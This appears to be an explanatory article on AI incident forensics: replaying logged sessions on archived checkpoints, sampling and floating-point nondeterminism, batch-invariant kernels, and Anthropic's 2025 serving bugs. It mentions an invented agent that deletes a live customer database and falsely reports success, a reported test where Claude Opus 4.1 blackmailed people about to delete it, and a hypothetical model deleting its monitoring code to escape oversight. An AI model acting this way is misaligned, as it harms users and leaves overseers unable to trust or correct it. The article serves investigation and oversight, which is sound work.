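# Replaying logged interactions on archived model checkpoints to investigate AI incidents

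## What a replay is and what must be kept for one

A replay is a fresh run of an AI model on a recorded interaction, or on part of one. Investigators use replays to find out why a model produced a harmful or puzzling output. With an exact copy of the model and a full record of the input it received, they can rerun the interaction as often as they like, change one detail, and examine the model's internal activations as it runs.

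A replay needs a checkpoint, which is a copy of the model's weights saved at one moment in training or deployment. The weights are the learned numbers that, with the architecture, determine how the model turns input into output probabilities. A replay also needs the transcript, which records in order everything the model received and produced, including its reasoning, its tool calls and their results. Replaying is part of what researchers call model forensics, the follow-up investigation of why a model took a concerning action.

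In an invented case, a software firm gives an AI agent access to its servers and asks it to remove unused test databases. Forty minutes later, the agent deletes a customer's live database, then reports in its closing message that the clean-up succeeded. An investigator wants to know what happened, step by step, and whether the agent would do it again if given the same task. She also wants to know what in the input led to the deletion, perhaps the vague instruction or a misleading database name, and what went on inside the model as it wrote the command, especially whether anything there marked the database as live. She can learn what happened from a good log, but she needs the model to investigate the other questions.

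### How a model picks its next token

A language model writes in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and it writes them one at a time. Whatever it can see when it writes the next one is its context. The model passes the context through its layers, and each layer computes a list of intermediate numbers for every token. These numbers are the activations. From the last layer's activations the model computes one score for each token in its vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores z into probabilities:

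p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is the temperature, which the operator sets. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) applies the formula to a customer-support agent with a toy vocabulary of four tokens, one for each action it might take. At a temperature of 1, scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0 give a 63.7% chance that the agent looks up the order, 20.2% that it escalates the case, 14.2% that it asks for clarification and 1.9% that it denies the request. Real vocabularies have tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens, and a real tokenizer would split a command name into several pieces, but the arithmetic is the same.

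The software then picks a token. The simplest method lays the probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1, draws a pseudo-random number, and takes the token whose stretch contains that number. In the toy example, any draw above 0.981 results in a denial. Operators often add cut-offs. Top-k keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest group of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. According to *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), most current inference engines use a faster method that adds random noise, scaled by the temperature, to each token's score and takes the token with the highest total. In both methods, an algorithm generates the random numbers from a seed, and the same seed yields the same numbers. The temperature, cut-offs and seed together make up the sampling settings.

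Each chosen token becomes part of the context for the next step, so one different token changes the input to every later step. In a chat, this may change only the wording. An agent's output, however, goes to an agent harness, the software that builds the model's prompts, runs its tools and manages its context. If one different token turns a harmless command into a harmful one, the harness will still execute it.

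A sampled run can still be repeated. Hydari and Iqbal state that the output is a deterministic function of the inputs if the weights, the context, the sampling procedure, the state of the random-number generator and the numerical execution are all fixed. Their demonstration loads two separate copies of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on an ordinary processor and gives both the same seed. The two copies should produce the same text token for token, even with sampling on throughout.

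### What to keep

Each input to that function is something an operator can store or lose. For an agent, the list looks like this:

- The checkpoint, in the numeric format that the provider served. Providers often compress weights to fewer bits, and an investigator who loads the uncompressed original is running a slightly different model. A product name will not do, because a provider can change the model behind it.
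- The exact token sequence of every call to the model. This includes the system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions and which users normally never see, as well as tool descriptions, retrieved documents and the chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before it acts or answers. Long sessions need special care. Many harnesses perform compaction, replacing earlier parts of the transcript with a summary so that the session fits the model's context window, and from then on the model sees the summary. A log that holds only the full conversation no longer matches what the model received.
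- The sampling settings, including the seed and the name of the sampling method, since the same seed leads to different tokens under a different method.
- The tool results, word for word, and where possible the state of the files and services behind them. The customer's database no longer exists, so nobody can query it again.
- The version of the agent harness. A changed parser or retry rule can turn the same model output into a different action.
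- The serving stack: the hardware, the kernels (low-level routines that do the arithmetic on the chip), the numeric precision, the batching and the routing through which the provider ran the model.

The serving stack is the item operators most easily overlook, and it matters because computers round the results of arithmetic. Most serving software lacks batch invariance, so a request's numerical result can depend on which other requests the server processes with it. *Vosti* (2026), which specifies a deterministic server, points out that fixing the kernels alone does not help if the scheduler or the cache gives them different input.

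No published list covers everything above, because each was written for a different problem. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, lists what an outside inspector would need to recompute a model's numbers to the last bit: the hardware model, the exact weights in their deployed format, the way the provider split the work across chips, the software versions with any custom kernels, and the batch size at each step, which is one extra integer. The list deliberately omits sampling settings. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, approach the problem from accident investigation and ask for prompts, reasoning traces, harness logs, seeds, temperature, the exact model version and the state of each tool before, during and after use, including details such as the contents of a shopping cart. They also want investigators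 to have access to the same model version in the same runtime environment, but they do not discuss batch sizes. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a 2026 post on the research site Alignment Forum, lists only the message history and snapshots of the file system, which are enough to start an investigation but not to rerun the interaction exactly.

How long the developer keeps these records also matters, because an incident may surface weeks after the session, when routine deletion may already have removed the transcript. Ezell and colleagues noted in August 2025 that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years where it had detected a violation of its usage policies. They recommend this pattern, with a default period that the developer extends when an investigation opens, and longer storage from the start for agents that handle money or other people's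 accounts. It doesn't cover customers with zero-retention agreements, for whom a full investigation may be impossible.

### Four ways to run the record again

An exact reproduction is a replay that generates the same tokens as the original run. The investigator loads the checkpoint, supplies the original input and seed, and runs the model. If the output matches, she knows that her checkpoint and settings are right and that the record is complete, which is very useful to confirm before she relies on them. She can't learn from a match how likely the deletion was, because using the same seed repeats the same random draw.

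In a teacher-forced pass, the investigator feeds the recorded input and output tokens through the model, instead of having it generate new ones, and reads off the probabilities and activations at each point. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes two equivalent ways to do this. In the slow form, the software predicts a token, compares it with the recorded one, and then appends the recorded one whether or not they match. In the fast form, it joins the prompt and output into one sequence and computes the scores for every position in a single pass. This is faster because the hardware can process many tokens in parallel. Karvonen and colleagues put its throughput at three to five times that of ordinary generation.

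For the deleted database, such a pass shows how probable each token of the deletion command was when the model wrote it. It also yields the activations an investigator needs to look for any internal sign that the database was live. The method works even where exact reproduction fails. If a replay on slightly different hardware picks the original token 99% of the time at each step, and the misses are independent, the chance of reproducing 500 tokens without a miss is 0.99 to the power of 500, or about 0.7%. After the first miss, the two texts diverge. In a teacher-forced pass, a miss doesn't change the text that follows, because the next token comes from the record. The only remaining error is the rounding difference in the computed numbers.

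The size of the error depends on how closely the replay's setup matches the original. Cankaya ran teacher-forced comparisons on several open models and found bit-identical results when hardware model, software, numeric format, batch size and division of work stayed the same, except for some models with integer-compressed weights. Moving one seven-billion-parameter model from version 11.8 to version 12.1 of CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, changed its internal activations by 1 to 5%. Karvonen and colleagues varied graphics processors and serving software on three small open models and report that over 98% of tokens still matched when both runs used the same seed. Errors of this size probably matter little for checking whether a concept was active in the model, but they would matter for settling a near tie between two tokens. A software mismatch can also make the error larger. For one of Karvonen's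 three models, switching to a different inference library produced discrepancies about as large as those from compressing the model's working memory to 8 bits.

A teacher-forced pass shows what the model computes on a sequence but not whether the model wrote it, because the pass produces activations for any text, including an altered transcript. Karvonen and colleagues note that a dishonest provider could write arbitrary text, run it through the model and hand over internal values that match it perfectly. A recorded seed reduces this uncertainty because it lets the investigator check at each position whether the sampler would have picked the recorded token.

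Resampling tests whether the incident would happen again. The investigator cuts the transcript at a chosen point, generates many continuations from there with new seeds, and counts how many end in a deletion. To have a 95% chance of seeing an action with a 2% rate even once, she needs about 150 continuations. If 100 continuations show no deletion, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. She also needs the original temperature. In Hydari and Iqbal's toy example, the chance of a denied request is 0.1% at a temperature of 0.5 and 7.9% at 2.0, so resampling at the wrong temperature could almost entirely hide a real problem.

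Moving the cut shows where the outcome became likely. If 3% of continuations from the start of the session end in deletion, but 90% of those from just after the agent read a certain configuration file do, that file is the place to look. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* suggests a binary search over turns for long sessions. The cut can also fall in the middle of the model's reasoning. The retained sentences then serve as a prefill, which is text placed at the start of the model's reasoning or answer for the model to continue.

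A counterfactual edit tests whether one element of the transcript caused the behaviour. The investigator changes that element, resamples, and compares how often the behaviour occurs with and without the change. The same post describes an experiment by Hopman and colleagues on Anthropic's 2025 model Claude Opus 4.1, in a test scenario where the model could blackmail people who were about to delete it. One line of the prompt told the model to analyse its situation and what that implied for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. The model resorted to blackmail in 86% of runs with that line and 18% without it.

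Edits can be coarse or fine. In one case study in *Why did my model do that?*, researchers asked Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, to polish a fundraising email. Among the files, they left a legal memo showing that the company's main client used its product to surveil an ethnic minority. The model raised the alarm in 65% of runs. Replacing the surveillance material with something mundane reduced the rate to zero, which showed that the memo was the trigger. Removing only the ethically charged content reduced it to 35%, so something else in the memo or the task also contributed.

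Investigators can't easily tell what an edit has changed. It may leave in part of what they wanted to remove, or also alter a second factor. Two factors can also each be enough to produce the same behavior, so that removing only one has no visible effect.

The four operations make different demands on the record:

| | Exact reproduction | Teacher-forced pass | Resampling | Counterfactual edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
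| Checkpoint | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Recorded tokens | input, plus output to compare | input and output | everything before the cut | everything before the cut, with the edit made |
| Sampling settings | yes, with seed | no | yes, without seed | yes, without seed |
| Tool results | yes | already among the tokens | yes, plus working or simulated tools for new calls | yes, plus working or simulated tools for new calls |
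| Harness version | yes | no, if the exact tokens survive | yes, once a continuation calls a tool | yes |
| Serving stack | in full detail | close match | close match | close match |

The teacher-forced pass is the least demanding of the four. Investigators who have the checkpoint and the tokens can run one even if they have lost the seed, the harness and the original servers.

### Storing activations or recomputing them

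Saving a run's activations takes far more storage than saving its tokens and recomputing the activations later. For example, if a model with one trillion parameters has 80 layers, and each layer produces 8,192 numbers per token at 2 bytes each, the activations come to 80 × 8,192 × 2 bytes, or about 1.3 megabytes per token. An agent session of a million tokens would then need 1.3 terabytes, compared with 2 terabytes for the model itself at 2 bytes per parameter. The tokens are vocabulary indices, and at 4 bytes each the whole session fits into 4 megabytes.

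The activations from two such sessions would take up more space than the model, and a large provider handles enormous numbers of sessions. The estimate is also low, because it counts one list per layer and ignores the many intermediate results within each layer. Cankaya calls storing all activations infeasible. The weights need to be stored only once and can be used for every transcript the checkpoint produced. An investigator who needs activations that nobody stored can therefore recompute them from the weights and tokens, with a teacher-forced pass each time.

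An operator can practically save only a fingerprint of the model's activations. Cankaya proposes a cryptographic hash of one set of activations from deep in the model, such as the last layer at the last token, since nearly everything computed earlier feeds into it. A hash changes completely if a single bit differs, so it works only for replays that reproduce those activations exactly. Karvonen and colleagues instead compress the activations with a random projection, which keeps similar inputs close together and so tolerates rounding differences. With two output tokens, their method could distinguish a model compressed to 4 bits from the original. An investigator with such a fingerprint could check whether her archived checkpoint is the model that deleted the database.

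### Misalignment or mistake

Besides asking what caused an incident, an investigator asks about responsibility, and in particular whether the model knew it was doing something its user did not want. The usual terms come from *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper by Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025). It defines misalignment as an AI system knowingly causing harm against the developer's intent, and a mistake as the system not knowing that its outputs would lead to harm the developer did not intend. Its example of a mistake is an agent that runs a power grid and overloads a transmission line because it does not know the line needs maintenance. The forensics literature has adopted this distinction but refers to the user's intent instead of the developer's. In *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an action is misalignment if the system knew the action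 violated the user's intent and went ahead anyway, and a mistake if the system caused harm without realising it.

"Knew" has a broad meaning here. Shah and colleagues include cases where training has given a model an instinctive bias, and cases where the model doesn't try to hide what it does. An agent that recognised the customer's database as live and deleted it to finish the job would count as misaligned, even if it had no ill will and reported the deletion openly. If the agent deleted the database because it thought it was a leftover test copy, that would be a mistake rather than misalignment.

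The remedy depends on why the model acted as it did. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a hypothetical model that deletes the code its developer uses to monitor it. If the model was confused, perhaps trying to speed the system up, a simple filter that holds destructive commands until a person approves them should be enough. A model that meant to escape monitoring would look for a way around the filter, so the developer would need much more expensive protection.

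The deletion looks the same either way, so *Model Incrimination*, a 2026 paper that investigates concerning behaviour in six test environments, argues that behaviour alone cannot establish misalignment. Its protocol draws hypotheses from the chain of thought, which may not reflect what drove the action, and then tests them by changing the environment. Since nobody has independent access to a model's reasons, the paper looks for agreement between experiments with different weaknesses.

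It can be unclear what "the model knew" means, because a model might represent a fact at one point in the text and not at another, or one part of the network might drive an action while another part represents it as wrong. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* avoids this problem by treating a motivation as any simple factor that helps to explain behaviour across many situations. Replays can test for such factors. The investigator can relabel the database so that nobody could mistake it for a test copy, and resample. If the deletions stop, a mistake is the better explanation. If they continue at the same rate, confusion over the label did not cause them, and she has to look for another cause.

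## Why the same prompt gives different outputs: the Thinking Machines experiment

The same prompt can produce different text even at temperature 0. At that setting, the software always takes the token with the highest score instead of drawing one at random, so the output should be repeatable without recording a seed. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post that Horace He wrote for the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, describes an experiment in which the lab sent one model the same prompt 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers.

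The lab used Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, a 235-billion-parameter model with downloadable weights, made by the Chinese company Alibaba. It ran the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, generating 1,000 tokens each time. All the answers began with the same 102 tokens. At token 103, after the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in", 992 answers continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". The answers diverged further after that, and the most common complete answer appeared only 78 times. After the lab replaced some of the server's arithmetic routines with batch-invariant versions, all 1,000 answers were identical.

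The lab's speed figures come from a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B. Willison notes in a short commentary with the same title as the lab's post, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, that the code published with the post also runs this smaller model. In the speed test, a server with one graphics processor (GPU) generated 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens each. This took 26 seconds with the standard settings of vLLM (a widely used open-source serving engine), 55 seconds with the first deterministic version, and 42 seconds after the lab improved one routine. The 61.5% slowdown that other authors quote compares 42 seconds with 26.

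### How other people's traffic changes a sum

Computers store most numbers in floating-point format, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds the rest away. The result of a long addition therefore depends on the order in which the numbers are added. Suppose a machine keeps three digits and adds 1230, 4, 4 and 4. If it adds them from left to right, it rounds 1234 back to 1230 after each step, so the total is 1230. If it adds them in pairs, it gets 1230 from the first pair and 8 from the second, and their sum, 1238, rounds to 1240. The true total is 1242. Real chips keep more digits, but the order still matters. Thinking Machines Lab added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different results.

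A language model computes its scores mainly by adding up products, often thousands at a time. The order of addition depends on how the kernel divides the work among the GPU's cores. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang et al., 2026) illustrates this with a row of four numbers on a chip with two cores. If the row is alone in the batch, the kernel splits it so that each core adds one pair, and the chip then combines the two results. If there are four rows, each core adds whole rows from left to right. With the numbers above, the same request would get 1240 when processed alone and 1230 when processed with others.

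The size of the batch depends on how many other requests the server is handling. A modern server adds new requests and removes finished ones between tokens, so the batch can change many times while the model writes one answer. Other users' requests affect the answer only by changing how the chip groups the additions, and none of their text enters it.

Most of these rounding differences have no visible effect, because at temperature 0 a difference changes the output only if it is larger than the gap between the two highest scores. After "1918, in", the model must have scored "Queens" and "New York City" almost equally, and the state of the batch determined which one it produced. The split of 992 to 8 therefore reflects how the server happened to group the requests, not the probability that the model gave to each wording.

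In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured where such near-ties matter. They ran four open models of 8 to 12 billion parameters on four types of chip, 50 times per setting, and compared the token probabilities up to the first point where the texts differed. The raw scores varied by similar amounts everywhere, but the probabilities varied noticeably only when they were between about 0.1 and 0.9.

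This follows from the formula that turns scores into probabilities. With two candidate tokens, a small change δ in the gap between their scores changes the probability p of the first token by about p(1 − p)δ. If δ is 0.02, a probability of 50% moves by half a percentage point, but one of 99.9% moves by only 0.002 points. Fu and colleagues suggest that a single run may therefore be enough to estimate how sensitive an output is to rounding. An investigator can use the transcript's token probabilities to mark the positions where two candidates were close.

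When one token changes, everything after it can change too. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, processed 350 requests one at a time on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, then repeated them under a load of six requests per second. The two outputs for each request usually matched for hundreds of tokens, and some matched for all 512. Once they diverged, they rarely matched again for more than a token or two. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the problem is especially pronounced in models that reason at length, because an early rounding difference can lead to a different chain of thought and a different answer. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, changed only the load on a server and got different answers to 33 of 1,319 school-level maths problems.

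### Why GPU concurrency is an incomplete explanation

Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got exactly the same result each time, although the chip used many cores and floating-point numbers. Many engineers used to attribute differing outputs to the GPU running thousands of operations at once and adding up the results in whatever order its cores finish. This can happen when a kernel uses an atomic add, an instruction that lets each core add to a shared total as soon as it is ready, but the lab points out that a language model typically uses no atomic adds when it generates text.

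The lab multiplied one row of numbers by a matrix, first alone and then in a batch with 2,047 other rows, and got different results for that row. Each number in the result was a sum of 4,096 products that could each be as large as a million, and the two versions differed by up to 1,669. Each version gave the same result whenever the lab repeated it. A server would likewise repeat its outputs if it received exactly the same requests at the same moments, but no user controls the other users' requests. The lab expects the same problem on ordinary processors and on Google's TPU chips.

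The distinction matters for replays because an operator can log the batch size at each step and an investigator can recreate it. If the order of addition depended on a race between cores, nobody could record it in a useful form.

*Recency Is the Wrong Axis* (2026) describes an exception: a model on Nvidia's GH200 chips that gave bit-identical results at only 30% of token positions when the researchers ran it twice in the same process. The deterministic mode of PyTorch, the software library they used, didn't help. They traced the fault to one attention routine in an Nvidia library, and after they switched it off, every position matched. An investigator should run the same input twice on the same machine before she compares the output with the original record. If the two runs differ, she can't attribute a mismatch with the record to the missing batch sizes.

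### Making kernels batch-invariant

A kernel is batch-invariant if it adds up the numbers for a request in the same order whatever else is in the batch. Operations that handle each number separately are already batch-invariant, so Thinking Machines Lab had to change only the three that involve sums.

RMSNorm is the simplest operation to make batch-invariant. It rescales each token's activations by their root mean square, which requires a sum of squares. The batch-invariant version computes each token's whole sum on one core, which leaves some cores idle when the batch is small. Splitting the sums across those cores would be faster but would change the order of addition, so the lab left them idle.

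Matrix multiplication, which applies the model's weights to the activations, takes up most of the computing time. A kernel normally divides the output into rectangular tiles and has one core complete all the sums in a tile. When there are too few tiles to occupy every core, standard libraries also split individual sums between cores. For small batches, they may also switch to a different chip instruction, which can add numbers in a different order. The lab used the same tile size and instruction for every batch. Its matrix multiplication ran about 20% slower than Nvidia's library.

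Attention is harder, because it adds up contributions from all the earlier tokens, and the server handles those tokens in different ways. It reads a prompt many tokens at a time (prefill), then generates the answer one token at a time (decoding). This "prefill" is unrelated to the text that an investigator places at the start of a model's answer, which has the same name. To avoid repeating work, the server keeps the attention data of earlier tokens in a cache. Suppose there are 80 tokens in the cache and 48 new ones, and a kernel works in blocks of 32. If it handles the two groups separately, it needs three blocks for the first and two for the second. If it handles all 128 tokens together, it needs only four blocks, so the sums are grouped differently. The lab's version writes the new tokens into the cache first, so that the layout is always the same when the kernel runs.

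During decoding, each request has only one new token to process, so a fast kernel has to split the sum over earlier tokens among several cores. Standard kernels set the number of pieces according to the load and might divide 1,000 tokens into four pieces of 250. The lab fixed the size of the pieces instead. With a size of 256, 1,000 tokens always make three full pieces and one of 232, however busy the server is.

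### What determinism costs

Later in September 2025, a second open-source engine, SGLang, added a deterministic mode based on these kernels. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports tests on Qwen3-8B with 50 trials each. In the hardest test, with prompts of different lengths cut from the same long text, the normal mode produced up to 18 different outputs for one prompt. The deterministic mode produced a single output for each prompt in every test. It was 34.35% slower on average with the two faster attention routines, and LMSYS recommended it mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

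The slowdown affects every request in the batch, including those whose users don't need determinism. Gond and colleagues measured this on SGLang. Their server generated 931 tokens per second with 11 ordinary requests. When one of the 11 required deterministic output, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and the rate fell to 415.

Their own system, LLM-42, keeps the fast kernels and checks the results afterwards. It works in a cycle of decoding, verifying and rolling back:

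1. The server generates a few dozen candidate tokens in the ordinary way, in whatever batch is running.
2. It feeds these tokens back through the model in a verification pass that always has the same shape, so that the additions always happen in the same order.
3. If the verification pass picks the same tokens, the server releases them to the user. If not, it keeps the tokens before the first mismatch, takes the verified token at that position, and discards the rest.
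4. It replaces the cached data from the fast run with data from the verification pass, since small errors there could affect later tokens, and continues from that point.

In one test of LLM-42, more than half of the requests needed no rollback. In the scenario with 11 requests, LLM-42 generated 911 tokens per second. Even when every request required determinism, the server recomputed at most 11% of the tokens. The approach suits incident records because an operator could turn it on only for selected traffic, such as agents with access to production systems.

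Neither method is enough if the investigator uses a different number of GPUs. Large models don't fit on one chip, so operators commonly use tensor parallelism, which spreads each layer's weights over several GPUs. In some layers, each GPU computes part of a sum, and the parts are then added together. Changing the number of GPUs therefore changes how the additions are grouped, even if the kernels are batch-invariant. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 combinations of batch size and GPU count with a fixed seed. On a set of competition maths problems, Qwen3-8B gave 12 different outputs per problem with standard kernels and 7.87 on average with batch-invariant ones. The researchers then arranged all the additions, within and between GPUs, in one fixed binary tree, and got the same output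 for each problem in all 12 combinations. This took 22 to 63% longer than standard processing.

Work from 2026 has made deterministic inference faster. Zhao and colleagues process each prompt on its own and pad the decoding batch to a constant size, which lets them keep most standard kernels. They report 15 to 324% more throughput than with batch-invariant kernels. Xin and colleagues noticed that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and that outputs vary because the engine switches between kernels as the batch changes. Their system, Detent, fixes the few values that determine the switch. With Detent, each token takes 1.04 to 1.17 times as long as with standard settings, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times in the deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM. Operators choose the fixed values to suit their traffic, so they would need to store them with the transcript, because a replay with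 other values may round differently.

### What operators and customers can use in late 2026

Both major open-source engines, vLLM and SGLang, now offer determinism as an option that is off by default. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes the feature as beta. Operators turn it on with an environment variable, and it runs on recent Nvidia, AMD and Intel chips and some of Huawei's Ascend chips. The developers have tested it on many models, including DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* now includes a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of the network for each token. The mode did not support such models at launch.

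Some model developers build deterministic kernels themselves. The technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes kernels that are batch-invariant and deterministic across training and deployment, with little loss of speed, and lists debugging as one of the reasons for using them. If a provider was running kernels like these when an incident occurred, an investigator with the weights would have a good chance of reproducing it exactly. She would still have to confirm that the server was using these kernels at the time.

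Customers who use a model through a provider's API can't turn on these options, because the provider sets them when it starts the server. A seed parameter, where the API has one, doesn't replace them. Hydari and Iqbal state in their tutorial on randomness in agents that a seed in managed services usually cannot remove variation from batching, numerical precision, routing or a change of model version.

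### What a seed adds

Most services run at temperatures above 0, where exact reproduction without the seed is practically impossible, even on a deterministic server. If the model gave each recorded token an 80% probability, a fresh run would match 100 tokens in a row about twice in ten billion attempts. Replaying with a logged seed removes this source of variation.

The same draw selects the same token only if the probabilities are the same. In the customer-support example from the previous section, "look up the order" covers draws from 0 to 0.637, and "escalate the case" comes next. A draw of 0.6365 selects the lookup, but if rounding moves the boundary to 0.636, the same draw selects the escalation.

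The software must also use the draws in the same way. Some samplers tie the random numbers to a request's position in the batch, so a request that moves to another position gets different numbers. Zhao and colleagues tie them to the request itself. SGLang computes its random noise from the seed with a hash function, which always gives the same output for the same input. It accepts a seed with any request, even when the deterministic mode is off, but then the probabilities may differ between runs even though the draws repeat. When the mode is on and a request has no seed, SGLang uses 42, so an investigator can work out the seed even if it is missing from the operator's log.

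### How long an exact match lasts

If rounding gives each token the same small, independent chance f of changing, a replay matches the original for n tokens with probability (1 − f)^n. When the output is sampled and the replay uses the correct seed, f is roughly the share of probability that rounding shifts from one token to another. If rounding moves the boundary between two tokens by 0.01 percentage points, one draw in 10,000 lands between the old and new boundaries and selects a different token.

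| Chance of a flip per token | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens | 1,000,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 90% | 0.005% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 37% | practically never |
| 1 in 400 | 8% | practically never | practically never |

At a flip rate of 1 in 10,000 tokens, a replay will probably match a chat answer of 1,000 tokens, probably won't match a chain of thought of 10,000 tokens, and has no realistic chance of matching an agent session of a million tokens. For a replay to match a million tokens even half the time, the flip rate would have to be about 1 in 1.4 million.

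The last row corresponds roughly to the Feynman experiment. The most common answer there made up 7.8% of the runs, which is about what a flip rate of 1 in 400 would produce over 1,000 tokens. The comparison is crude because flips are concentrated at near-ties rather than occurring at a constant rate, and a prompt with a single obvious answer may produce none. Still, the comparison suggests that a flip rate of 1 in 10,000 is too low for open-ended text on a busy server with standard kernels.

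An investigator can avoid much of this problem by replaying a long session in pieces. An agent session consists of many separate calls to the model, and the log contains the input to each. Suppose a million tokens of output come from 1,000 calls of 1,000 tokens each, and the flip rate is 1 in 10,000. If she starts every call from its recorded input, about 900 of them should match the log. The other 100 or so show her where the model was close to writing something else. If she ran the whole session from the beginning, the first flip could change a command and therefore the tool results that follow.

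### When an investigator needs identical bits

An investigator can answer most questions about a model's behaviour without reproducing the original run exactly. To find out whether the agent that deleted the customer's database had registered it as live, she can use a teacher-forced pass, which feeds the model the logged tokens so that a different token choice can't change the text that follows. The recomputed numbers will differ slightly from the originals. When Xin and colleagues recomputed the probabilities of generated tokens with standard software, only 1.0 to 47.7% of them matched the originals bit for bit. One reason is that the recomputation processes all the tokens at once, whereas the original run generated them one at a time, so the kernels grouped the sums differently. When both runs used Detent's kernels and settings, every probability matched.

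A difference in the last bits is usually harmless. In the tests by Fu and colleagues, the probabilities of about 90% of the leading candidate tokens varied by less than 0.01% across 50 runs, and only about 1% varied by as much as 5%. They measured the effect of changing the batch, not of reading tokens instead of writing them, but both effects come from rounding errors in the same sums. A probe for a concept such as "this database is live" should tolerate errors of this size, but such a pass shouldn't be used to claim that the model preferred one command to another by a fraction of a percentage point.

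An investigator who wants to know how often the agent would delete the database can resample without reproducing identical bits. With 100 continuations and a true rate of 50%, chance alone gives the estimate a standard error of five percentage points, far more than rounding is likely to add. The exception is a service that runs at temperature 0, where every replay on a test machine with little other traffic may give the same harmless answer, although the live service would sometimes give a different one. A single rerun of the Feynman prompt, for example, would have had a 99.2% chance of missing the "New York City" branch. To estimate the risk for such a service, the investigator has to vary the batch size as real traffic would.

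She needs identical bits when the exact numbers are the evidence. She needs them if the operator stored only a cryptographic hash of the activations and someone disputes that the archived checkpoint or the transcript is genuine. She also needs them if the deletion depended on a near-tie and she wants to establish that a particular batch decided the outcome, or if she suspects a fault in the serving software, such as a compiler error. When she investigates such a fault with deterministic replay, she can swap one component of the serving stack and know that any change in the output came from that component.

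## When the fault lay in the serving software: Anthropic's 2025 quality bugs

Three faults, one of them a compiler error, made Anthropic's Claude models give worse answers in August and early September 2025. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), an engineering post of 17 September, attributes all the problems users reported to infrastructure bugs rather than to the models' weights.

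Anthropic had faced similar complaints in April 2024, when users suspected that Claude 3 had become worse since its launch. In a comment that Willison reproduced on his blog, Jason Clinton of Anthropic replied that tens of thousands of identical servers all loaded the same unchanging model file and ran the same software, and that he saw nowhere for drift to occur. The 2025 bugs show that an unchanged model file isn't enough to keep output quality constant. By then, Anthropic was running Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs, and offering it through its own API, Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. Each type of chip needs its own optimisations, any of which can change the output.

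### Short requests on long-context servers

On 5 August, Anthropic's routing software began to send some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for a forthcoming context window of one million tokens. Users got poorer answers, though the post doesn't explain why this configuration harmed short requests. The bug affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing, which distributes requests among servers, sent more short requests to the wrong servers. The share of Sonnet 4 requests affected peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. On the cloud services, the peak was 0.18% on Bedrock and less than 0.0004% on Vertex AI.

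Misrouting affected a larger share of users than of requests. About 30% of those who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Even a low rate per message can affect many heavy users. If each message independently had a 0.8% chance of being misrouted, someone who sent 45 messages would have a 30% chance of at least one misrouting. The routing was also "sticky", so follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the message before. Some people therefore had trouble for a whole session while others noticed nothing, and their reports contradicted each other.

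The post doesn't describe how engineers reproduced this bug. It should have been the easiest of the three to reproduce, since an engineer who suspected the routing could send the same prompt to both types of server and compare the answers. Without that suspicion, she could easily have missed it, because in early August more than 99% of test prompts sent through the normal route would have reached a correctly configured server. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September and finished rolling it out on Bedrock, the last platform, on 18 September.

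### Thai characters in English answers

On 25 August, Anthropic deployed a faulty configuration to the TPU servers behind its API. A performance optimisation then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely. An answer to an English question might have a Thai greeting in the middle, and programmers saw obvious syntax errors in generated code. The corruption affected Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when Anthropic reversed the change. *Anthropic status* (Willison, 2025) cites an earlier notice in which the company reported that the Opus models were disrupted for 56.5 hours.

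Anthropic did not publish the share of requests affected or how its engineers reproduced the error. It did add tests for unexpected characters to its deployment process. Such tests suit this bug because software can easily recognise its symptom, unlike the symptoms of the other two bugs.

### The missing top token

The compiler bug affected the step in which the server picks a token. Claude's sampler usually applies a top-p cut-off of 0.99 or 0.999, so it must find the most probable tokens. On TPUs, one copy of the model runs on dozens of chips, and sorting the probabilities means moving data between them. Anthropic therefore used approximate top-k, which finds the most probable tokens quickly but tolerates some errors among the least probable. A bug in XLA:TPU, the compiler that translates the model's code into instructions for the chip, sometimes made this operation return completely wrong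 results, which could leave out the most probable token.

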